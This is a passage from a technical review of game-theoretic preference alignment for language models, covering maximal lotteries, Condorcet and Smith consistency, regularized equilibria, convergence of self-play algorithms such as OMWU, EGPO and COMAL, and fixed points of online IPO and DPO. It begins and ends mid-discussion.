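A has the lowest Borda score but is twice as probable as C in the Nash equilibrium. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model would score B and C equally and A lower. A policy that splits evenly between B and C loses 55% of the time to one that always answers B.

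In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two, so a response can become less likely when more people prefer it. If the share who prefer C to A rose from 65% to 75%, with the other preferences unchanged, C's probability would fall from 17% to 12.5%. A rival that responds with C would do better against A than before, so the equilibrium would shift from A toward B, which beats C.

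### Maximal lotteries and von Neumann winners

Voting theorists discovered this equilibrium long before language models were trained on comparisons. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) with the idea of a maximal lottery. A lottery is a probability distribution over candidates. It is maximal if its expected majority margin against every other lottery is at least zero, where the margin of i over j is the share of voters who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. Without ties, the margin is 2 · P(i over j) − 1, so a maximal lottery is the same as an equilibrium policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* extends the result to annotators who choose at random when they are indifferent. Dudík and colleagues call the same object a von Neumann winner in their work on dueling bandits, the problem of learning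 which option is best by repeatedly comparing pairs, such as two rankings of search results.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule with two consistency properties, given some basic requirements such as continuity. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, so would the combined group. Composition-consistency means that adding near-identical variants of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' probabilities, and that the variants share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they ran only against each other. No deterministic rule has both properties under the same requirements. The original theorem described voters only as fractions of a population. Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice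 Revisited*.

Composition-consistency is valuable for text because text can always be reworded in many ways. In the running example, adding enough rewordings of A and B reverses their Bradley-Terry ranking, but the equilibrium still places its probability on the versions of A.

*Jackpot!* also includes a small experiment in which Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, had to name a favorite color after training on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Three of five simulated people ranked the colors blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. After RLHF, the model nearly always answered red, which has the highest Borda score. After training on the preference game, it nearly always answered blue. When the team removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. With three simulated people whose preferences formed a cycle, training on the game produced each color about a third of the time,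 while RLHF settled on a single color. The experiment shows that training can reach both predicted targets when there is one prompt and three one-word answers, which is far simpler than open-ended text.

### When the equilibrium mixes

A method is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that the preference game has this property if no two responses are tied. They also proved that an equilibrium policy puts all its probability on a single response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, in which case the equilibrium is unique.

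If there is a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives it beats any policy that sometimes gives another response, so the latter can't be an equilibrium. If there is no Condorcet winner, a rival can beat any policy that always gives the same response by giving one that a majority prefers.

Smith consistency extends this idea to cycles. The Smith set is the smallest set of responses such that a majority prefers each member to every response outside it. Liu and colleagues proved that an equilibrium policy produces only responses in this set. If a policy sometimes produced others, a rival policy could draw only from the set, in the same proportions as the original. The rival would win half the time against the original's responses from inside the set and more than half the time against those from outside, so the original could not be an equilibrium. An equilibrium doesn't have to use the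 whole set. In one of the paper's examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium divides its probability equally among three of them and never produces the fourth.

Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium will usually be mixed. They model each annotator's ranking as a series of draws without replacement, in which the chance of drawing a response is proportional to its weight. If the number of annotators is fixed and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly as 1/√n. They conclude that the game can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization.

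The cycles in this model, however, appear because a small panel of annotators gives noisy majorities. A random annotator prefers i to j with probability λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j)), where λ is the weight, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of log λ. In the full population of annotators, the response with the largest weight is therefore a Condorcet winner, and there are no cycles. The mixture that results from the cycles depends on who happened to be on the panel, and it would disappear with a large enough panel.

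### The regularized game

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π over π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed opponent, this is IPO's objective with the opponent's policy as μ. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((Pπ)(y)/β)

where (Pπ)(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This equation also describes GRPO's stationary policies when groups have two responses, a random annotator judges each pair and the penalty is the modified one that follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), except that β/2 replaces β. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

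Munos and colleagues proved that the regularized equilibrium is unique. One way to see this is to suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the equation. Taking the difference of their logarithms, multiplying by π − ρ and summing over responses gives

KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π) = (1/β) · the sum over i and j of (π(i) − ρ(i)) · P(i over j) · (π(j) − ρ(j))

Since P(i over j) + P(j over i) = 1, the double sum equals half the square of the total of π − ρ. That total is zero because each policy's probabilities add up to one, so both divergences are zero and the policies are the same.

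The regularized equilibrium can rank responses differently from the unregularized one. For the 100 annotators in the running example and a uniform reference policy, the solutions are:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
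| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is more probable than A until β falls below 1/(4 · log 4), about 0.18. As with IPO, A has a higher win rate than B only if the opponent answers C less than one ninth of the time. When A and B are equally probable, they therefore each have probability 4/9 and C has 1/9. A's win rate is 0.25 higher than C's at that point, so log 4 = 0.25/β. In the cycle example, A is less probable than C until β falls below about 0.036, although without the penalty A is twice as probable as C.

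The equilibrium condition also limits how badly the regularized policy can lose. A rival that always gives response y wins with a probability of at most

½ + β · log(1 / π_ref(y))

With three equally likely responses and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.61, while the actual value is 0.52, reached by a rival that always answers A. The bound can be useless for long texts. If the reference policy gives an answer probability e^(−100), the bound exceeds 1 unless β is below 0.005. Grouping different wordings of the same answer would tighten the bound, because the group has a higher total probability than any single wording.

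### Other payoffs and preference matching

The payoff can also be a function Ψ of the preference probability. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) determine which choices of Ψ preserve the properties above when there are no ties.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
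| Condorcet consistency, and mixing whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The same, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Smith consistency | The same, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

The last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at ½. The log-odds function, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), satisfies all three conditions. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this payoff is r(i) − r(j), so the opponent has no effect on which response is best and the game reduces to maximizing the reward. If the model doesn't hold, the game still selects the Condorcet winner, but reward maximization may not.

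These properties determine which responses the policy may use, but not how often it uses them. For the cycle above, log-odds payoffs give A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.51 and 0.16, close to the original equilibrium. A payoff that counts only which response the majority prefers gives each a probability of one third.

Shi and colleagues then ask whether some payoff could make the equilibrium equal a target policy that represents the range of opinion, such as the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues. They require every response to have the same payoff C against itself. The payoff of response i against response j must be a smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities, because under the Bradley-Terry model that ratio is all that can be learned from comparing two responses. Neither C nor f may depend on the number of responses. They prove that no payoff rule meeting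 these conditions makes the target the unique equilibrium for every possible target.

The role of n is easiest to see with payoffs of the form f(x) = c + k/x. If the first player uses the target policy π, its average payoff against response j is

c + π(j) · (k · (n − 1) − c + C)

At a unique equilibrium that uses every response, this must be the same for every j, so the expression in parentheses must be zero. If c, k and C don't depend on n, it can be zero for every n only if k = 0 and C = c. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium. The construction works if the payoffs can depend on n, but n is enormous and unknown for text.

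The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, whose equilibria can approximately match preferences. When rewards are close together, the Bradley-Terry probability is about ½ + (r(i) − r(j))/4. With a uniform reference policy and β = ¼, the regularized equilibrium is then roughly proportional to e^r, which is the preference-matching policy. With two responses, the equilibrium gives the more popular one 69% of the time for a 70–30 split, but only 86% of the time for a 95–5 split. This approach also has the gibberish problem from Xiao and colleagues' first experiments.

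### Majorities, minorities and polarized responses

Without a KL penalty, if 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, that response is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. Brandl and colleagues contrast this with random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favorite, so the two responses would have probabilities of 51% and 49%. A KL penalty makes the policy less one-sided. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the more popular response has a probability of 52.5%, and β has to fall to about 0.002 before that reaches 99%.

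Even when the equilibrium mixes responses, it doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. In the cycle example, the largest group's first choice, C, has the lowest probability, and the smallest group's first choice, B, has the highest. Munos and colleagues defend the equilibrium as better aligned with diverse preferences. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, a second prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y, and each group is otherwise indifferent. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response one third, whereas a tiny change in the groups' sizes can make reward maximization switch entirely from one response to another. But if the groups make up 23%, 38% and 38% of the population, respectively, their formula gives Y a probability of 38%, although only the smallest group favors it, and gives Z 23%.

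Horwitz and colleagues object that an average win rate treats a polarizing response like a broadly acceptable one. This happens in the running example, where the equilibrium policy always gives A, which 45 of the 100 annotators rank last. They propose games in which each player gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and report that this improved safety in their experiments without a significant drop in the ordinary win rate. The effect depends on which outcomes count as bad. Their main analysis concerns the risk of meeting a strong opposing response, and reducing that risk would favor A, which never wins less than half the time, over B, which wins only 45% of the time against A. To protect the 45 annotators who dislike A, the players would have to consider risk across annotators. The framework allows this, but it requires data that identify annotators or groups. Win rates also don't measure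 how much each annotator cares, and a later section examines the resulting loss in average utility.

### Errors in the preference model

Developers don't know the true preference matrix, so they train a preference model, a network that takes two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time holds only under this model's estimates.

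Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which pairs the annotators saw. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, its estimate for each pair converges to the true preference probability, however often the pair appears. They acknowledge that with limited data the estimates are less accurate for rarer pairs. If no annotator compared two responses, the choice between them would depend on how the network generalizes.

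Shi and colleagues treat the model's errors as another function Ψ. Their first condition implies that the equilibrium still selects the Condorcet winner if the model predicts the right majority for every pair and even odds for a response against itself. Smith consistency also requires the model's estimated probabilities that response i beats response j and that j beats i to add up to one. They point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Developers could enforce it by averaging the model's estimate for i over j with one minus its estimate for j over i.

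However, narrow majorities are easy to get wrong. Even though 55% of annotators prefer A to B, B would win more than half of 100 comparisons about 13% of the time. A preference model that learned this mistaken majority would make B the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would move from always answering A to always answering B. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium changes gradually as the estimates change.

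### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent poorly represents a varied population of annotators and criteria. In their game, n policies compete, and each tries to maximize its average win rate against the others, minus a KL penalty. Their convergence guarantee requires all players to use the same preference model. A variant that gives players different preference models performed well in their experiments but has no formal guarantee.

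With a shared preference model, adding players doesn't change the symmetric equilibrium. All players use the same policy there, so each one faces n − 1 copies of it. The average win rate against identical copies equals the win rate against one of them, so the equilibrium condition is the same as in the two-player game. Any benefit from the extra players must come from the path training takes.

Wu and colleagues' general definition also lets an annotator compare one response with a whole group, which can change the target. Suppose three players each submit a response, a random annotator from the running example picks the best, and players with identical responses share the win. If two players always answer A, the third wins one third of the time by answering A but 45% of the time by answering B, so always answering A is no longer an equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the symmetric equilibrium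 is for each player to answer A 65% of the time and B 35% of the time.

When three players choose between two responses, the equilibrium still gives no probability to a response that less than a third of people prefer. With n players, the threshold is 1/n. As n grows, the equilibrium approaches proportional representation, where each response's probability equals its share of first choices (55%, 40% and 5% in the running example). Developers can't compute the payoffs of these games from the preference matrix, because the two populations in the first section have identical matrices but different first choices. Annotators would have to judge whole groups of responses instead.

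## What the convergence theorems for preference games prove

Every preference game has an equilibrium, and the obvious way to find it is self-play, in which a policy competes against copies of itself and shifts probability toward the responses that win. When preferences form a cycle, self-play can circle the equilibrium indefinitely, and most of the theorems below concern ways to prevent this.

### Why self-play circles

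The standard self-play update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · (Pπ_t)(y) + constant

where (Pπ_t)(y) is y's win rate against the current policy, η is the step size, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights. It is a special case of mirror descent.

Suppose the equilibrium policy π* gives every response some probability, as in the earlier cycle example, where A has probability 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. Every policy then wins exactly half the time against π*, and an update changes KL(π* ‖ π_t) by

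log( average of e^(η · ((Pπ_t)(y) − ½)) over responses y from π_t )

A policy wins half the time against itself, so the exponent averages zero. Since e^x is at least 1 + x, the average inside the logarithm is at least 1, so the change is never negative. Each update moves the policy further from π* unless the policy is already at an equilibrium.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a preference cycle among three responses, with majorities of 80% and 90%. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an algorithm based on multiplicative weights, all spiralled away from the equilibrium.

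The problem does not arise when one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), as A does in the running example. With small enough steps, A's probability then rises at every update, and self-play converges to always answering A.

Even when the policies cycle, their average can converge. A player's regret is how much more it would have won by always playing the best single policy in hindsight. Cai, Luo and colleagues show in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) that the duality gap of the average policy equals the players' total regret divided by the number of updates T. With suitable step sizes, regret grows more slowly than T, so the gap approaches zero. But this guarantee covers a mixture of all the models produced during training, not any single model.

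Cai and colleagues also showed how to turn average-iterate guarantees into last-iterate ones. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm in the background but plays the running average of its policies. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover the win rates that the background algorithm needs. After t rounds, they equal t times the win rates against the opponent's current average, minus t − 1 times those against the previous average. The resulting algorithm, A2L-OMWU, has a duality gap of order (log d)/T after T updates, for every T, where d is the number of responses. Applying it to language models would require training a network to imitate each new average, which the theorem doesn't cover.

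### Anticipating the next policy

Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) prevents the spiral by adding a trial policy, τ. Each update has two steps:

log τ_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · (Pτ_t)(y) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · (Pτ_{t+1})(y) + constant

The first step uses the previous trial's win rates to predict the next policy. The second step starts again from π_t and uses the win rates against that prediction.

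Here are the first three updates for the cycle example, starting from the uniform policy with η = 3:

| Updates | Plain self-play (A, B, C) | KL from equilibrium | OMWU (A, B, C) | KL from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.087 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.34 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.37, 0.36 | 0.092 | 0.27, 0.38, 0.35 | 0.083 |
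| 3 | 0.24, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.094 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.35 | 0.080 |

The policies are nearly the same, but plain self-play is spiralling away from the equilibrium and OMWU toward it. Close to the equilibrium, each update increases the KL divergence by about 2.3% under self-play and reduces it by about 2.3% under OMWU. At that rate, OMWU needs about 300 updates to reduce the divergence by a factor of 1,000. The duality gap is a less reliable sign of progress because it rises in both runs, from 0.033 to 0.048 for self-play and to 0.044 for OMWU.

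In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that OMWU converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium has full support, meaning it gives every response a positive probability. The result also requires a step size η below ½ divided by the largest value of |P(i over j) − ½|, which allows η up to 3.3 in the cycle example. After a burn-in period, the bound on the KL divergence shrinks by a constant factor per update. Researchers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially. If the game has several equilibria, OMWU approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

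An earlier theorem required a unique equilibrium, and its bound on the burn-in contained the factor e^(4 · log(d)/m), where m is the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. Chen and colleagues replaced this factor with 1/m⁶, which reduces it from about 280 billion to about 47,000 in the cycle example. Chen and colleagues believe that their bounds are far from tight. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that OMWU's last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the guaranteed rate depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

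### Algorithms for the regularized game

Adding a KL penalty with weight β moves the equilibrium but makes it easier to reach. In Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues proposed, the current policy competes against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy. With a fixed step size η, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls exponentially to a floor of order η/β. If η is chosen to suit the number of training steps T, the final divergence is of order 1/T.

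Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, removed this floor. EGPO also takes a trial step and then a real one, and both steps pull the policy toward the reference. If the win rates are exact, then after T updates

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π*_β ‖ π_0)

where π*_β is the regularized equilibrium. The same algorithm can reach a duality gap of ε in the original game after about 1/ε updates, with a uniform reference policy and β = ε/(4 · log d). Cai and colleagues object that such results require developers to set the penalty in advance and cover only the end of the run. By that standard, an algorithm could simply output the average of all its policies at the last step.

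These proofs assume that each response has its own adjustable number, as in a table. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues instead study policies with shared parameters. They prove that a self-play method equivalent to online IPO (discussed in a later section) converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. To remove that condition, they use a proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This splits training into a series of games that are easier to solve because their total penalty is larger, while the target remains the original β-regularized equilibrium.

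### Reaching the original equilibrium by moving the reference

Another approach is to solve a regularized game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) proved in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that each round reduces the KL divergence from the set of equilibria of the original game, and that the sequence of solutions converges to one of them. Within a round, their algorithm, MPO, approaches the regularized equilibrium exponentially fast, but the theorem gives no convergence rate across rounds.

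COMAL uses the same idea. Liu and colleagues prove that its last iterate converges even if it solves each regularized game only approximately, provided that some equilibrium has the same support as the initial policy.

In the running example with β = 0.1, the first regularized game in this procedure gives A a probability of 0.54. The second game uses the resulting policy as its reference and raises A's probability to 0.67. After ten games, it is about 0.99. The full-support condition fails because A is a Condorcet winner, but the procedure still converges.

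The table summarizes the guarantees, omitting logarithmic factors in the step counts. The entries for SPPO, ONPO, INPO and Nash-MD come from a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. ONPO is an optimistic form of mirror descent, and INPO applies mirror descent to the regularized game using a loss on pairs of responses.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium | What shrinks | Rate, or updates to reach error ε | Main conditions |
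|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Original | Duality gap of the average policy | 1/ε² | Exact inner optimization |
| ONPO | Original | Duality gap of the average policy | 1/ε | Exact inner optimization |
| A2L-OMWU | Original | Duality gap of the last policy | (log d)/T | Exact win rates and averaging |
| OMWU | Original | KL divergence | Exponential after burn-in | Full-support equilibrium |
| Nash-MD | Regularized | KL divergence | 1/T | Step size suited to T |
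| INPO | Regularized | KL divergence | 1/T | Policies stay near the reference |
| EGPO | Regularized | KL divergence | (1 − ηβ)^T | Tabular policy |
| EGPO, small β | Original | Duality gap of the last policy | 1/ε | Uniform reference, β chosen in advance |
| MPO | Original | KL divergence | Exponential within a round, no overall rate | Each regularized game solved closely |
| COMAL | Original | KL divergence | No overall rate | Equilibrium with the initial policy's support |
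| Proximal point | Regularized | Worst-case shortfall from an even payoff | 1/ε to 1/ε² | Well-behaved parameters, growing batches |

### Which assumptions hold for text

Full support is the least realistic assumption. It fails when there is a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium policy then always gives that response. It also fails when one response, such as a string of gibberish, loses to all the others, because an equilibrium policy never gives it. Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on random games constructed from policies that were already equilibria, so full support usually held. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover every preference matrix.

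The rates also depend on d, the number of possible responses. EGPO's theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2d + 1). At β = 0.1, reducing its bound on the KL divergence by a factor of 1,000 takes about 490 updates with three responses and about 140 million with a million. OMWU's guaranteed exponent is proportional to m³, and m can't exceed 1/d. Actual training may converge much faster than these bounds guarantee, in which case the theorems don't explain its speed.

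Most of the theorems assume exact win rates. EGPO's analysis allows random errors, which add at most 4σ² · log(3d)/β to the expected KL divergence, where σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. In a three-response game at β = 0.1, keeping this term at 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per response for each half of an update. The analysis also requires the errors to average zero. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would change the game and its equilibrium.

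Several algorithms require solving an optimization problem at every update, and developers can only approximate the solution with a few gradient steps. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge with ten such steps per update. Wang and colleagues note that it's hard to know when a policy has reached the regularized equilibrium, so in practice MPO changes its reference policy on a fixed schedule.

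EGPO and OMWU avoid the inner problem by taking single gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss. These steps match the theory only if the training pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most of those responses are meaningless strings, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

The results of Tiapkin and colleagues come closest to covering neural networks, but they require gradients large enough that training cannot stall far from the equilibrium. The paper verifies its conditions for tabular policies and one restricted class of parameterized policies, not for language models. In its simulations with neural networks, EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilize training.

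### Finding responses the policy rarely produces

A policy can't learn about a response it never samples. But a response that is extremely rare at first may be important at the regularized equilibrium, because the equilibrium can change probability ratios by a factor of up to e^(1/β), as IPO can.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, constructed a game in which INPO almost never finds the responses it needs. With n samples per round, its duality gap stays above a constant through round T with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

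4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this permits about 1.8 billion samples without substantial progress.

ENPO also trains an explorer policy, which samples responses for which the existing data give little information about how the current policy compares with its alternatives. The number of samples it needs no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. However, in round t, the theoretical version compares t(t + 1) responses with t opponents each, which is about a million comparisons in round 100. It also returns either the best policy from the run or a mixture of all of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover the last policy. A variant called BENPO keeps the sum of the duality gaps over T rounds to order log T, but must solve an entire game exactly in each round.

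### What the language-model experiments measure

Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on safety-related prompts, using another Gemma 2 model as the judge in both training and evaluation. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for MPO. EGPO won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD and 51% to 53% with MPO. MPO narrowly beat Nash-MD, despite its lower win rate against the reference. These results contain no cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, although the paper describes them as non-transitive.

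The COMAL team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with an equal mixture of two reward models as the judge in both training and evaluation. COMAL won 60% of comparisons with iterative IPO, 64% with INPO and 79% with DPO. It beat the original model 90% of the time, while ordinary IPO did so 93% of the time and iterative IPO 94%. This is consistent with COMAL aiming for an equilibrium, since the equilibrium policy in the running example also beats a weak opponent less often than a rival policy does. COMAL used a weaker KL penalty in its first round than in later ones, while each baseline kept one setting throughout. That may explain part of its advantage, but COMAL still won at least 57% of comparisons with both iterative IPO and INPO on Qwen2.5-7B, where all three used the same settings.

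Tiapkin and colleagues used a different judge for evaluation than for training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, and used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to judge the results. Nash Prox won 53% of comparisons with online DPO and 56% with online IPO. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

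These win rates give a lower bound on a policy's duality gap, but they don't measure its distance to equilibrium. If a rival beats a policy, a player could gain by switching to that rival, and the rival's win rate shows how much. COMAL's 79% win rate over DPO implies that the DPO model's gap was at least 0.57 under that judge. No model in the comparison beat COMAL, so its lower bound is only zero. Training a new rival specifically to beat the finished policy would be a stronger test.

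Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version of ENPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini compared responses with a fixed baseline on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The simplified ENPO won 58% of comparisons at its best setting, and INPO won 54% at its best. With the largest steps and weakest penalty, INPO fell to 30%, below the untrained model's 35%, while the simplified ENPO performed best there. This is good evidence that the simplified ENPO is more stable, but the training feedback came from a single reward model. Because that model gives each response a single score, it can't produce a majority cycle, so the experiment didn't test the case that motivates most of these algorithms.

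### Solving the game for each prompt

Developers can also look for an equilibrium when a user sends a prompt, without changing the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes sampling N responses and having a preference model compare every pair, which defines an N-by-N game. The paper's Best-of-Nash algorithm computes the game's equilibrium exactly by linear programming, then draws a response from it.

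A faster alternative, Nash Mirror Descent, runs an optimistic form of self-play on the N responses and returns the average policy. Here each policy is a list of N probabilities, so the average is easy to compute and use.

For Best-of-Nash, the duality gap against all possible responses is at most three times the preference model's root-mean-square error times a coverage factor, provided the number of samples is several times larger than this factor. The coverage factor is 1/π_ref(y) for the least likely response y. With three equally likely responses, the factor is 3, so an error of 0.02 guarantees a gap of at most 0.18. For text, the factor is so large that the guarantee isn't useful for the full set of possible responses. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the product of error and coverage by more than a constant factor.

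With 64 samples per prompt from a version of Llama 3, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 63% to 74% on summarization, and from 24% to 49% on UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers to 100 prompts from each dataset. Nash Mirror Descent reached win rates of 73% and 47%, but 100 prompts are too few to distinguish the two algorithms. The preference model had to make 2,016 pairwise comparisons for each prompt before the system could answer.

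## What happens when models are retrained on their own outputs

The targets of DPO and IPO depend on the comparisons and the reference policy, and developers often change both during training. They sample new responses from the current model, collect preferences between them and train again. Some also replace the reference policy with a recent version of the model. Each round then has a different target, so any long-run convergence would be to a fixed point of the whole loop, meaning a policy that another round would leave unchanged.

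### Online IPO and self-play

In online IPO, both responses in each pair come from the current policy, and a preference model labels them. IPO's optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((Pμ)(y)/β), where μ is the distribution that supplies the responses. At a fixed point μ equals π, so

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((Pπ)(y)/β)

This is the equilibrium condition of the regularized preference game. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, who proved the equivalence in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, also showed that online IPO and self-play have the same average update direction. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, both methods change the number for y in proportion to

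π(y) · [A(y) − average of A under π], where A(y) = (Pπ)(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Updates stop when A is the same for every response, which is the equilibrium condition again. The shared target doesn't guarantee convergence.

A variant called IPO-MD samples both responses from a geometric mixture ν, proportional to π^(1−m) · π_ref^m, where m is the weight on the reference policy. Its fixed point satisfies the equation above with Pν in place of Pπ, as does the fixed point of the practical version of Nash-MD, in which the current policy plays against ν. Raising both sides to the power 1 − m and multiplying by π_ref^m gives

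ν(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((1−m)(Pν)(y)/β)

So the mixture is a regularized equilibrium with a penalty of β/(1 − m), but the trained policy is not. Horwitz and colleagues list IPO-MD among the algorithms that target the β-regularized equilibrium, but this is only approximately true when m is above zero. For the 100 annotators, with β = 0.1 and m = 0.25, IPO-MD's fixed point gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.04, compared with 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05 at the β-regularized equilibrium.

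Calandriello and colleagues compared the online algorithms on summarization, using a policy with 770 million parameters and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO and 62% with Nash-MD, and was statistically indistinguishable from IPO-MD. IPO-MD won 61% of comparisons with Nash-MD. These two algorithms have the same fixed point when their settings match, so the gap between them must come from the path of training or from the separate tuning of each algorithm.

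Online DPO and online IPO generally have different fixed points. If a share p of annotators prefers the first of two responses and the reference policy is uniform, the log-odds of that response at the fixed point are (p − ½)/β under online IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under online DPO. These are equal only when p = ½. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the usual RLHF optimum is a fixed point of online DPO.

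When it doesn't hold, switching from offline to online data can reverse the result. Suppose developers fully minimize the DPO loss in every round, with β = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference policy. For the 100 annotators, the first round uses uniform comparisons and gives B a probability of 0.99. The new policy almost never answers C, so the second round relies almost entirely on comparisons between A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.88. Later rounds settle at about 0.85 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.01 for C.

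### How sampling affects IPO in a single round

On-policy sampling, which takes responses from the current policy, can also improve IPO's ranking. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues point out that if nearly every sampled response is the Condorcet winner, IPO ranks that response first, because its win rate against the samples is about one half and every other response's is lower. They also prove that for any preference matrix, some sampling distribution μ ranks every member of the Smith set above every response outside it. But for some preferences with a consistent majority order, a bad choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last.

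Sampling good responses more often also tends to concentrate the policy. IPO's log-odds of i over j, relative to the reference policy, are

(1/β) · the sum over k of μ(k) · [P(i over k) − P(j over k)]

Two good responses both beat gibberish almost every time, so comparing them with gibberish gives little information about which is better. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −5, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. If 90% of sampled responses are the worst one, IPO makes the best response 1.3 times as likely as the second-best. If 90% are instead divided between the two good ones, the best response becomes 8 times as likely as the second-best. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences in which a few good responses are far better than a long tail of bad ones.

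DPO gives the same answer in both cases, because the Bradley-Terry model holds. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has the same minimizer for all distributions μ that include every response if and only if the preferences fit that model.

### A model of the loop

Chen and colleagues then study what happens when developers repeat IPO, minimizing the population loss exactly in each round. Their model has two controls. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of responses that come from the current policy, while the rest come from a fixed distribution π₀. The refresh rate α determines how closely the reference policy follows the current one. A round of training then gives

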